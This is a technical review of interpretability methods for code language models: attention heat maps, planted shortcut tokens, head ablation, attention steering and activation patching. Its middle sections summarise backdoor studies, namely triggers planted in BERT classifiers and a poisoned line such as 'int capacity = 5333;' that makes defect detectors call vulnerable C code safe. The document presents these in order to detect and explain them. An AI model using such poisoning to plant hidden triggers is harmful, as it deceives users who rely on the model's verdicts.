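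In models that generate code, newlines can receive even more attention. In *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recorded which token received the highest attention weight on three sets of Python tasks, excluding the sinks at the start of the input.

| Model | Share of cases in which a newline ranked first |
|---|---|
| CodeGPT, 0.1 billion parameters | 24.8% |
| PolyCoder, 0.4 billion | 32.4% |
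| CodeGen, 2 billion | 90.8% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 78.2% |

Zhang and colleagues think the model collects information about each line at its newline and reads it from there in later layers. A highlighted newline would then stand for the whole line, so replacing the newline token might have little effect even though the information stored at its position mattered. This possibility doesn't fit any of the three explanations above, and it would look the same as a sink on a heat map.

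Their evidence that newlines summarize lines of code is indirect. They added special tokens to collect the content of each line and tuned models to read mainly from those. With about 30% of the usual stored vectors, the models reached 97 to 110% of their original performance on the three benchmarks. So a model can learn to work from line summaries, but this doesn't prove that ordinary newlines already contain them. Copying a newline's internal vectors from one program into another would be a better test.

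In the first layer, however, attention was spread fairly evenly over the tokens. If CodeBERT's first layer behaves similarly, adding up attention by line mostly measures line length, which would affect both LineVul's line rankings and the `path_name` example. Zhang and colleagues studied decoders, though, and CodeBERT is an encoder, so its first layer may behave differently.

Training data may also influence which tokens become sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that Llama 2 and OLMo use both the opening marker and the first delimiter as sinks in ordinary prose, while Llama 3.1 uses only the opening marker. It suggests that training on more code prevents delimiters from becoming sinks, because delimiters carry more meaning in code. This is only a hypothesis, based on a few models that also differ in other ways.

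### Planting a decisive word

With ordinary inputs, researchers have to guess which tokens the model used. They can instead choose a task where the relevant word seems obvious. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* treats a verb's subject as the correct attribution when a model chooses between singular and plural verb forms. But the model might use another clue in the sentence. Researchers have more control if they plant a clue during training.

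Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol for this with text classifiers:

1. Copy some of the training texts, insert invented tokens, and set each copy's label according to those tokens. The copies add 20% to the dataset.
2. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on texts where the label depends only on the planted tokens. The first model should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
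4. Compute attributions for the first model and check whether the planted tokens rank highest.

The third step is to verify that the planted tokens matter. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while the models trained on original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on the original texts fell by less than one percentage point.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of clue. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Precision is the share of planted tokens that an attribution method ranked first, for the first kind of clue, or in the top two, for the others. The table shows their results averaged over three datasets and all three kinds of clue.

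| Method | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average of the entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.83 | 0.85 |

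The length of each token's gradient vector, one of the simplest methods, worked best for BERT. Averaging the entries of the same gradient worked much worse, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For the BiLSTM, integrated gradients did better than gradient length, so a ranking of methods on one architecture doesn't carry over to another.

Integrated gradients also depended heavily on its settings. With the mask baseline, explaining BERT's probability instead of its logit lowered the average precision from 0.65 to 0.46, but using more steps along the path made little difference. The paper on decomposition methods left out integrated gradients partly because users normally have no ground truth, such as a planted clue, for choosing these settings.

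These results are relevant to LineVul because it uses CodeBERT, whose design is based on BERT. Al Debeyan and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to plain gradients and DeepLift because the other two gave only positive scores for LineVul. Yet gradient length, which is also never negative, found the planted tokens best in BERT. Integrated gradients may therefore have highlighted some comments by mistake, although we can't tell how often from a test on English text.

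Bastings and colleagues also report a single training run for each model, and the clues in this test were unusually strong. A real detector may combine weak evidence from many tokens, which is harder to identify. The LIME results suggest this, since LIME found nearly all the single-token clues in BERT, but its precision fell to 0.59 for one of the two-token clues.

### Does attention find planted words?

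*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues did not. It assigned random labels to beer reviews, changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a BiLSTM on them. Only the articles could reveal the label, so the model must have used them to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, and an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs.

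In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review revealed the label. When these were in the first half, the model gave them 15.9% of its attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. The same training setup could therefore produce a heat map that highlighted the revealing articles in one run and one that missed them in the next. When the revealing articles were in the second half, the model gave the articles in both halves about equal attention.

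The attention weights didn't identify the decisive words. This may be because a BiLSTM mixes neighbouring words, so attention to a noun can retrieve information about the article before it.

Attention does better in tests on transformers with planted triggers. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, trained models to reverse their classification of a review when it contained a chosen trigger, such as the word "entirely". They looked for heads in which most positions gave their highest weight to the same token, and checked whether that focus moved to the trigger when it was present.

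When heads were grouped by what they normally focused on, 74 to 93% of the models with a planted trigger had at least one head that shifted in each group, compared with 0 to 28% of the models without one. The contrast was clearest in heads that normally focused on separators, where 80 to 93% of the triggered models and at most 1% of the others showed a shift. Gradient-based scores for the attention weights also became concentrated on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same agreement between attention and gradients.

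Attention can therefore reveal a decisive token, but possibly only in some heads. On film reviews, attention shifted to the trigger in an average of 14 of the 47 separator heads, all in the last few layers. Summing attention over all 144 heads could hide much of these shifts. Lyu and colleagues also knew the trigger when they measured them, whereas a programmer looking at a heat map doesn't know which heads to trust.

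Planted triggers can also expose errors in gradient scores. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a trigger linked to French output and separates the model's internal activity into features. It reports that late-layer features can have high gradient scores because they help produce French words, even when changing them doesn't control the response to the trigger.

### A planted line in C code

In *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) trained defect detectors to associate an inserted line with safe code. They added unused statements, such as `int capacity = 5333;`, to vulnerable Devign functions and relabelled those functions as safe. The altered functions made up 2 to 5% of the training data. When the researchers added the line to vulnerable test functions, the detectors gave the wrong answer in 75 to 87% of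 cases, depending on the model.

One way to find the planted line is to delete one line at a time and look for an unusually large change that reverses the prediction. This identified the correct line in 91 to 100% of the test functions across five models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. The search took about 3.5 seconds for an average function of 55 lines.

The high success rate is partly a result of how the test was designed. Hussain and colleagues used only functions whose prediction had changed from "vulnerable" to "safe" when they added the line. Deleting the line restores the original function, so the prediction must change back. The search can fail only if that change isn't unusual enough or if deleting another line has a larger effect. The experiment therefore confirms which line was decisive, but it is weaker evidence of how well deletion would find an unknown cause.

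Results on functions without a planted line are more informative. For CodeBERT, the search wrongly reported a trigger in 59 to 67% of these functions, depending on how the researchers defined an unusual change. About half of these false alarms were lines with only a curly brace. For PLBART, another code model, braces accounted for at most 7% of the false alarms.

Deleting a brace breaks the syntax, which could by itself change a prediction, but PLBART's predictions rarely changed on equally broken code, so the effect depends on the model. CodeBERT may have used the brace to recognise the structure of the code, or removing it may have shifted attention to other tokens. Setting the brace's value vectors to zero without deleting it would help separate these two explanations.

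Each of Hussain and colleagues' test functions contains a line that determined the detector's answer but has nothing to do with the flaw. A faithful attribution should rank that line first, so the functions would suit a comparison of attention and gradient scores well, though Hussain and colleagues didn't compute either.

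## Switching off attention heads, layers and neurons

Deleting or replacing a token tests whether the model used that token. Researchers can also leave the input code unchanged and switch off part of the network, such as an attention head, a layer or a few neurons in a feed-forward block. If the output changes, the model was using that part.

### What head ablation measures

*Zero ablation* sets a head's output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which removes only the part specific to the current input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a third version, which leaves the head on but makes every position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions.

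In the worked example, the detector's only head added 0.4 to the "vulnerable" logit. Zero ablation lowers the logit to 0. If the head adds 0.3 on average across many functions, mean ablation lowers it only to 0.3. Giving `strcpy`, `len` and the semicolon equal attention weights makes the logit (3 − 2 + 0)/3, or 0.33. The logit therefore depends on the head, but hardly on the head's particular attention weights.

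Measuring a head's importance is therefore different from measuring a token's. Zero ablation removes the head's contributions from `strcpy` (0.6) and `len` (−0.2) together, so it can't show which token the detector relied on. A head that puts most of its weight on the decisive token may also be dispensable, because other heads carry the same information.

Zero and mean ablation can give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

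### "Safety detectors" in Gemma

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) used ablation in *Dissecting the Black Box* to study how a language model recognises vulnerable code. They ran Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 26 layers and eight attention heads per layer, on 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They didn't fine-tune the model for the task.

They ranked the heads by how differently each one concentrates its attention on the two kinds of code:

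I = (m_vul − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vul)

Here m is the average of the highest attention weight, and H is the entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The analysis used only functions that the model classified correctly, and left out the first input token because it is often an attention sink. A negative score means the head concentrates more sharply on safe code.

The top five heads all had negative scores. Head 2 in layer 5 (L5-H2) came first with −0.49, followed by L2-H2 (−0.42) and L21-H5, L7-H6 and L0-H2 (−0.41 each). Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors". They suggest that the heads recognise safe patterns such as boundary checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

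However, the score doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, and it is sensitive to the length of the code. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n. If the vulnerable functions were two and a half times as long as the safe ones, such a head would score about −0.5 × ln 2.5 = −0.46 without detecting anything. Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report the lengths, but they counted an average of 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer in vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 in safe ones. These counts presumably add up activity over all tokens, so a difference in length could explain much of the gap.

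They then removed parts of the model. They used mean ablation for layers and zero ablation for heads and neurons.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
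| Head L0-H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The only head in the table is L0-H2, which ranked fifth. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablation results for L5-H2 or the other three, although they describe L5-H2 and L7-H6 as causally necessary. An ablation result for one head can't validate a ranking of 208 heads. A proper test would remove each head in turn and check whether those with the most negative scores had the largest effects.

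The one result the paper does give contradicts its explanation. After L0-H2 was removed, 95.1% of the safe functions kept their correct label, but the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had detected before. If the head detected safety and the model treated missing safety as a sign of danger, removing the head should have made the model call more safe code vulnerable.

The 100% baseline also makes the effects look larger than they are. Al Atiiq and colleagues tested the ablations only on functions that the model had classified correctly, so any changed prediction could only lower the accuracy. A random disturbance would also flip some borderline predictions, but in the full dataset some of those flips would correct mistakes.

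The percentages fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions the model classified correctly, it had missed 65% of the vulnerable ones and labelled about four fifths of all the code safe. Removing almost any useful part might then make the model more likely to give its usual answer, "safe", which would explain why detection suffered most.

Layers 7 and 11 fit that pattern less well. Without layer 11, the model was wrong about 94% of the vulnerable functions and 35% of the safe ones. If it had always given one of the two answers, it would have flagged safe code almost six times as often as vulnerable code. More likely, the damaged model sometimes gave no usable answer. That would mean the model needs layer 11 to answer the question, but doesn't necessarily recognise flaws there.

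The neuron result is more consistent with how the neurons were chosen. Al Atiiq and colleagues picked the 20 neurons in layer 7 whose activity was highest on vulnerable code relative to safe code, and removing them halved detection. But they didn't remove 20 other neurons for comparison, and they don't mention choosing the neurons on one set of functions and testing them on another.

### Controls for head ablation

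Even the code that switches off a head can be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model had to complete a repeated four-word sequence, such as "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄. w₁ w₂ w₃", with w₄.

An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Removing one head requires setting its slice to zero before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output. The effects measured in these two ways were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

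Accuracy can also hide the effects of ablation. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so switching off a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing its answers. It got 0% of the simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its score. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which changes gradually in both cases. The Gemma study reports only accuracy, which can't distinguish a slight loss of confidence from a complete reversal.

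To check whether the important heads mattered more than random ones, Huang selected the top five on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, making the right word about a third less likely. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers as the top five. No random set of either kind matched the top five.

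The layer-matched comparison is especially relevant to L0-H2 because four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers. Later layers build on what the early ones produce, so removing an early head may disturb many tasks at once. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), separately removing three randomly chosen early heads from a 7-billion-parameter model changed its maths score by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. The paper therefore calls for 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers as a control.

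Removing random heads usually affects code benchmark scores much less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and its scores fell by 2.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, and by 1.2% on MBPP, a similar set. Switching off L0-H2 lowered Gemma's overall accuracy by 14.1 percentage points, which seems large by comparison. But the random heads could come from any layer, and the tasks and models differed, so this comparison can't replace a control that switches off other first-layer heads in Gemma.

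A head can also be important without being specific to the task. Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was larger than for random heads, but not significantly (p = 0.078), and it shrank when the test was repeated with 500 examples (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the difference was significant (p = 0.001). The main finding, that the selected heads mattered more than matched random heads, held in all three runs. A similar test on Gemma could show whether removing L0-H2 also harms tasks unrelated to security.

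A head may matter even if removing it alone has no effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed four heads from the first layer of a transformer, first separately and then together. Removing one at a time lowered accuracy from 0.843 to between 0.596 and 0.831, depending on the head. Removing all four lowered it to 0.151, a drop almost twice the sum of the separate drops, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. Kadem and Zheng add that some backup heads become active only when researchers remove others, so a model can seem to have had more spare capacity than it used.

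### Strengthening the prompt while a model writes code

Other researchers try to improve a model's answers by changing how strongly it depends on certain tokens.

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, observed that code models attend less to the task description as they write more code. Some of this decline is unavoidable. With even attention, a description of 100 tokens would receive half the attention after 100 tokens of code and a fifth after 400. Tian and Zhang suspected that the decline causes errors, so they developed a way to strengthen the description's influence.

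Their method, selective prompt anchoring, doesn't change any attention weights. At each step it runs the model twice, once on the full input and once with the chosen words masked, and combines the logits:

new logits = masked + ω · (full − masked)

The difference in brackets is the effect of ablating the chosen words. Setting ω = 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a higher value exaggerates the effect. The best value averaged about 1.28.

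In the main experiment, the method took effect only when the model's first program had failed a test. This gives the model a second attempt without putting any correct program at risk. Tian and Zhang also report results with the method always on. These are the shares of HumanEval tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Unchanged | Always on | Only after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 15.3% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
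| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 66.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 75.6% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 33.6% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| StarCoder2, 16 billion | 67.7% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 81.7% | 84.7% | 86.2% |

The average gain was 4.7 percentage points when the method was always on and 7.4 points when it was turned on only after a failure. The first figure is the fairer measure of the effect of strengthening the description.

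The gains show that the description affects the code and that the models would often do better if it affected the code more. They don't show that declining attention caused the errors, since the method would work the same way whatever made the description's influence weak. Tian and Zhang point out that the models gained 11.7 points on tasks with long descriptions and only 1.1 on those with short ones. But the models had solved only 30.8% of the tasks with long descriptions, compared with 74.3% of those with short ones, so the long ones also left more room for improvement.

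They also tried strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as important in the study by Kou and colleagues. This gained 3.7 points on HumanEval, compared with 5.5 for strengthening the whole natural-language description. Evidently, some of the words that programmers left unmarked also help the model.

### Changing the attention weights themselves

PASTA, an earlier method, does change attention. It emphasises chosen tokens by lowering the weight of all others in selected heads (*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, 2025). Tian and Zhang tested it on three older models, where it gained 1.2 points on HumanEval, equivalent to two of its 164 tasks. Their own method gained 7.3 points on the same models. PASTA's small gain is weak evidence against attention as a cause, because the selected heads may have been the wrong ones for writing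 code.

Changing attention worked better on a code-reading task. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) asked models whether a statement about a Java program's output was true. They then obfuscated the programs without changing their output, for example by giving variables meaningless names or adding code that does nothing.

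CodeSteer analyses the program to find the tokens that depend on the input and also affect the output. While the model writes its answer, the tool multiplies the attention weights by a factor that is higher for these tokens, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It does this in about a quarter of the heads in several late layers, choosing the heads that already gave these tokens the most attention.

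On programs from a Java version of HumanEval, obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering with CodeSteer raised it to 77.4%. Across four models and two datasets, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the lost accuracy. Naming the same tokens in the prompt, instead of steering attention to them, generally helped less and sometimes did harm. Because CodeSteer changes attention weights directly, these results are better evidence than Tian and Zhang's that attention can affect a code model's answers.

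Rong and colleagues don't report what happens when they raise attention to random tokens or steer random heads, so how much the choice of tokens matters is uncertain. On the HumanEval cases with renamed variables, steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 40.2% to 78.3%. The starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing between true and false, so part of the gain may come from fewer unusable answers.

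Steering didn't help when obfuscation changed the meaning of a single expression, evidently because the model still misinterpreted the right line when it attended to it more. When the researchers swapped the branches of an `if` statement and negated its condition, accuracy was 71.1% without steering and 70.8% with it.

A successful intervention shows that attention can change a model's answer, but the model's ordinary attention weights may still not explain its answers. To test a heat map by intervention, researchers would have to lower the attention to the highlighted tokens and check whether the output changes more than when they do the same to other tokens with the same total weight. A failed attempt to improve a model, such as Dangal and Shakya's with ordinary text, is also inconclusive, because answers can change without improving.

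### Amplifying whole heads

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked models to finish short lines of Python with the right number of closing parentheses. They multiplied the entire output of selected heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Unmodified, GPT-2 XL always failed when the line needed three or four parentheses, but amplifying ten heads raised its accuracy to about 100%.

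In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each achieved about 100% accuracy. This redundancy makes single-head ablations hard to interpret. The heads a model needs are also not always worth amplifying. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4% when Rai and colleagues added five heads to the amplified set that activation patching had identified as important but that couldn't affect the output directly.

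The benefit hardly extended to writing whole programs. On HumanEval, amplifying 20 heads chosen for the parentheses task raised Llama 2's success rate from 11.6% to 17.1%, but CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores each changed by only one task.

Intervening elsewhere in a model can also shift its attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) amplified directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with correct or incorrect code. Attention to the test cases in the prompt rose by 14.6 percentage points with the correct-code directions amplified and fell by 12.7 with the incorrect-code ones. The paper concludes that writing correct code depends on attending to the test cases, but the intervention could have affected the code by another route and shifted attention as a side effect. The two measurements also come from different layers,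 16 and 25, which may explain some of the difference between them.

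## Activation patching in models that read and complete code

Switching off an attention head can show that a model needs it, but not what information the head carries. Activation patching narrows this down, because the replacement activation comes from a second input that differs from the first in a known way. In the most detailed example on code, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) worked out how a very small transformer, with four layers and 32 attention heads, completes the names of a function's arguments. The model was trained on English text and Python code. It has no feed-forward layers, so only attention heads can add to the residual stream.

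### How a small model completes an argument name

A docstring is the description under the first line of a Python function. One prompt begins with `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option)`. Its docstring has lines for `:param state` and `:param size`, then a third line that ends after `:param`. The correct next word is `shape`, because it follows `size` in the definition.

On simpler prompts, the model was right about 75% of the time, but those prompts allow shortcuts. A model could count the `:param` lines and pick the argument in the same position, or rule out names the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak added more names to the definition so that these shortcuts would fail. The model was still right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

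They then made three kinds of contrast prompt, putting random words in place of

- the answer, `shape`, in the definition
- the other names, `state` and `size`, in the definition
- `state` and `size` in the docstring.

Everything else stayed the same. They copied activations from each contrast run into the original run and measured how far the logit of the right name fell relative to that of the strongest wrong name. The table shows the main route they found. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so head 1.4 is head 4 in layer 1.

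| Head | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | `size` in the definition | the comma after it |
| 2.0 | that comma | `shape` in the definition |
| 1.4 | `size` in the docstring | the last `:param` |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | `shape` in the definition | the last `:param` |

After layer 2, the vector at `shape` encodes that `size` came before it, and the vector at the last `:param` encodes that the previous line described `size`. The two heads in the last layer match these vectors and copy `shape` to the position where the model predicts the next token.

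### Where attention patterns helped and where they misled

Al Atiiq and colleagues chose heads by the shape of their attention and then ablated one of them. Heimersheim and Janiak instead used patching first, to find which heads wrote important information and where, and then used the attention weights to infer where each head had probably read it. For example, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attended from the last `:param` to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the right one.

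Attention patterns also helped identify a head that patching had missed. Head 1.4 can find `size` in the docstring only if an earlier head has marked it as the word after a `:param`. None of the contrast prompts changed `:param`, so patching couldn't reveal that earlier head. An extra experiment that replaced one `param` token, along with the attention patterns in layer 0, pointed to head 0.2.

Elsewhere, the attention weights alone would have been misleading. Head 2.0 attends strongly to a comma, which would look like an attention sink on a heat map, but patching shows that the comma's vector carried information about `size` that the model needed. This kind of evidence was missing for the idea that newlines summarize lines of code, although one comma in a tiny model doesn't settle what newlines do in larger models.

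Head 0.5 illustrates the opposite error. Its attention to earlier copies of the current word looks like a search for repeated names, but the head matters mostly because it transforms the current word's vector. Patching its output changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. When Heimersheim and Janiak forced every position in the head to attend only to itself, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1.

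For head 1.2, only the attention weight on the start-of-input token made a difference. Changing that weight affected how much the heads in the last layer attended to names in the docstring. The effect was small, at most 0.2 in the logit difference, but it means even the weight on a typical attention sink can affect the output indirectly.

Head 1.4 appears twice in the table because it behaves differently at different positions. At a comma, it attends to the last few tokens, while at a `:param` it attends to the word that followed the previous `:param`. Many heat maps average attention over all positions, which would blend these two patterns.

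As a final test, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and gave all the others their activations from a contrast run. The model was then right 42% of the time. Keeping three more heads raised this to 58%. Removing two particular heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%, so some heads make the right answer less likely. An attention weight has no sign, so it can't distinguish these heads from helpful ones.

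### Scoring automatic methods against the circuit

A *circuit* is a set of heads and connections that carries out one task. Finding one by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backward. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from a contrast run and measures how much the output probabilities differ from those of the full model. If the difference is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

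Conmy and colleagues used the docstring circuit as one of their reference answers when comparing ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the model to keep, and HISP, which ranks parts by gradients. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a method ranks a part of the reference circuit above a part outside it. Chance is 0.5. "KL" means that the method's objective was to preserve the full model's output probabilities, and "logit" means that it used the logit difference for the right name.

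| Method | Connections, KL | Connections, logit | Parts, KL | Parts, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.938 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.941 |
| HISP | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.881 | 0.889 |

The gradient method, HISP, came last in every column, but the comparison of connections puts it at a disadvantage. HISP ranks parts, so Conmy and colleagues had to include every connection between two highly ranked parts. The gap between HISP and ACDC is about 0.15 to 0.18 for connections and only 0.05 to 0.07 for parts.

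Another problem is that HISP's scores in the KL columns are hard to interpret. HISP's formula uses gradients from the unchanged run. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing in the model has changed, so its gradient is also zero.

The same paper introduces edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It uses the task-specific measures from the ACDC study instead of KL divergence. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that a later method outperformed both ACDC and edge attribution patching on agreement with hand-found circuits and on running time, and that ACDC often takes hours to find a circuit.

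All these scores measure agreement with what researchers had found by hand, and on the docstring task the hand-found connections are a poor substitute for the model. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed the connections without testing them, for lack of suitable software. Conmy and colleagues ran the test, giving everything outside each circuit its activation from a contrast run:

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
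|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found heads, all connections between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-found connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high KL threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, low KL threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

With only the 37 hand-found connections, the model on average scores a wrong name above the correct one. The 98-connection circuit that ACDC found behaves much more like the full model, but when it is compared with the hand-found circuit, every connection outside those 37 counts as an error. A high score against a hand-found circuit therefore measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, even though the hand-found circuit was itself produced by patching.

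### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Running a circuit alone and comparing it with the full model is a more direct test, but the result depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test on the docstring circuit with several ablations. When they disabled individual connections, the circuit performed significantly better if they substituted average activations rather than activations from a contrast prompt. Restricting the circuit to the token positions Heimersheim and Janiak specified also changed the scores a great deal, and the low scores suggest that the model performs relevant computation at other positions.

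Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a GPT-2 circuit for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should end in "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Disabling connections at the specified positions, instead of whole heads, gave a median recovery well above 100%. The scores also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit can match the model on average and still explain a single prediction poorly.

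A tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly shows why no single ablation is the correct one. The model computes the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only position information. Setting that connection to zero removes this information and breaks the model. Replacing it with the activation from another input of the same length has no effect, because the positions are the same. The connection is therefore part of the circuit only under the first ablation. ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues scored them against the version defined by the second ablation, which matched the way the methods search.

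### When names and comments contradict the code

The docstring model is far smaller than the models programmers use. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) applied patching to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to find out what happens when a function's name or comment suggests one behaviour but its code does something else.

The researchers wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets. In the first snippet of each set, the wording and the code agree. In the second, a small change makes the wording misleading, such as "odd" in place of "even". In the third, the wording stays the same and a small change alters the code, such as `1` in place of `0`. Each model had to predict each snippet's output, and the code's actual behaviour counted as the right answer.

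| Model | Wording and code agree | Misleading wording | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Correctness fell by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched what the wording suggested. The models made similar mistakes when they wrote unit tests. The share of correct assertions, which state what the function should return for a given input, fell by 18.5 to 43.9 points. Up to 15% of the assertions used an input for which the wording and the code imply the same result, so a test could pass without revealing the conflict.

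The size of the drop in output prediction partly reflects how Abdelsalam and colleagues chose the snippets. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the consistent version correctly and then followed the misleading wording in the conflicting version, so at least a quarter of all combinations of model and pair were certain to go from right to wrong. The drop shows that such conflicts can mislead these models, but not how often they do so in ordinary code.

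To locate the conflict inside the models, the researchers copied the residual stream at one position and layer from one snippet's run into the other's, in both directions. Recovery, the share of the gap that a patch closes, was highest at three kinds of position:

| Position | Layer of highest recovery (median) | Recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
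| The readout, where the model predicts the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the others have 32. The first and last rows largely result from the method, since a patch near the input or the output nearly recreates the other run. The middle row is more informative. Between the changed word and the readout, a run typically had only one token with a recovery of at least 0.3, although the average was 3.67. Abdelsalam and colleagues call these *carrier tokens*. The median recovery of these tokens, 0.52, excludes anything below 0.3 and uses each token's best layer, so it doesn't represent the typical effect of the code in that span.

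In one example, Qwen2.5 received a snippet that contained the misleading word "odd" and whose correct output was `True`. Recovery was highest first at "odd", then at a `0` in the code's test for even or odd numbers, and finally at the readout. The `0` was the same in both snippets, so whatever the patch transferred at that position must have come from the wording.

In a heat map of a deeper layer, a bright `0` would suggest that the model had checked the code, even though the vector at that position also carried the misleading word.

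The pattern was similar when the models wrote tests. The researchers gave a model its own assertion up to the expected value, for example `assert compute(4) ==`, and patched each position before that value. Recovery peaked around layers 8 to 10 for carrier tokens in the prompt and around layers 11 to 13 for those in the partly written assertion. A misleading name can thus influence an expected value through text the model has already generated.

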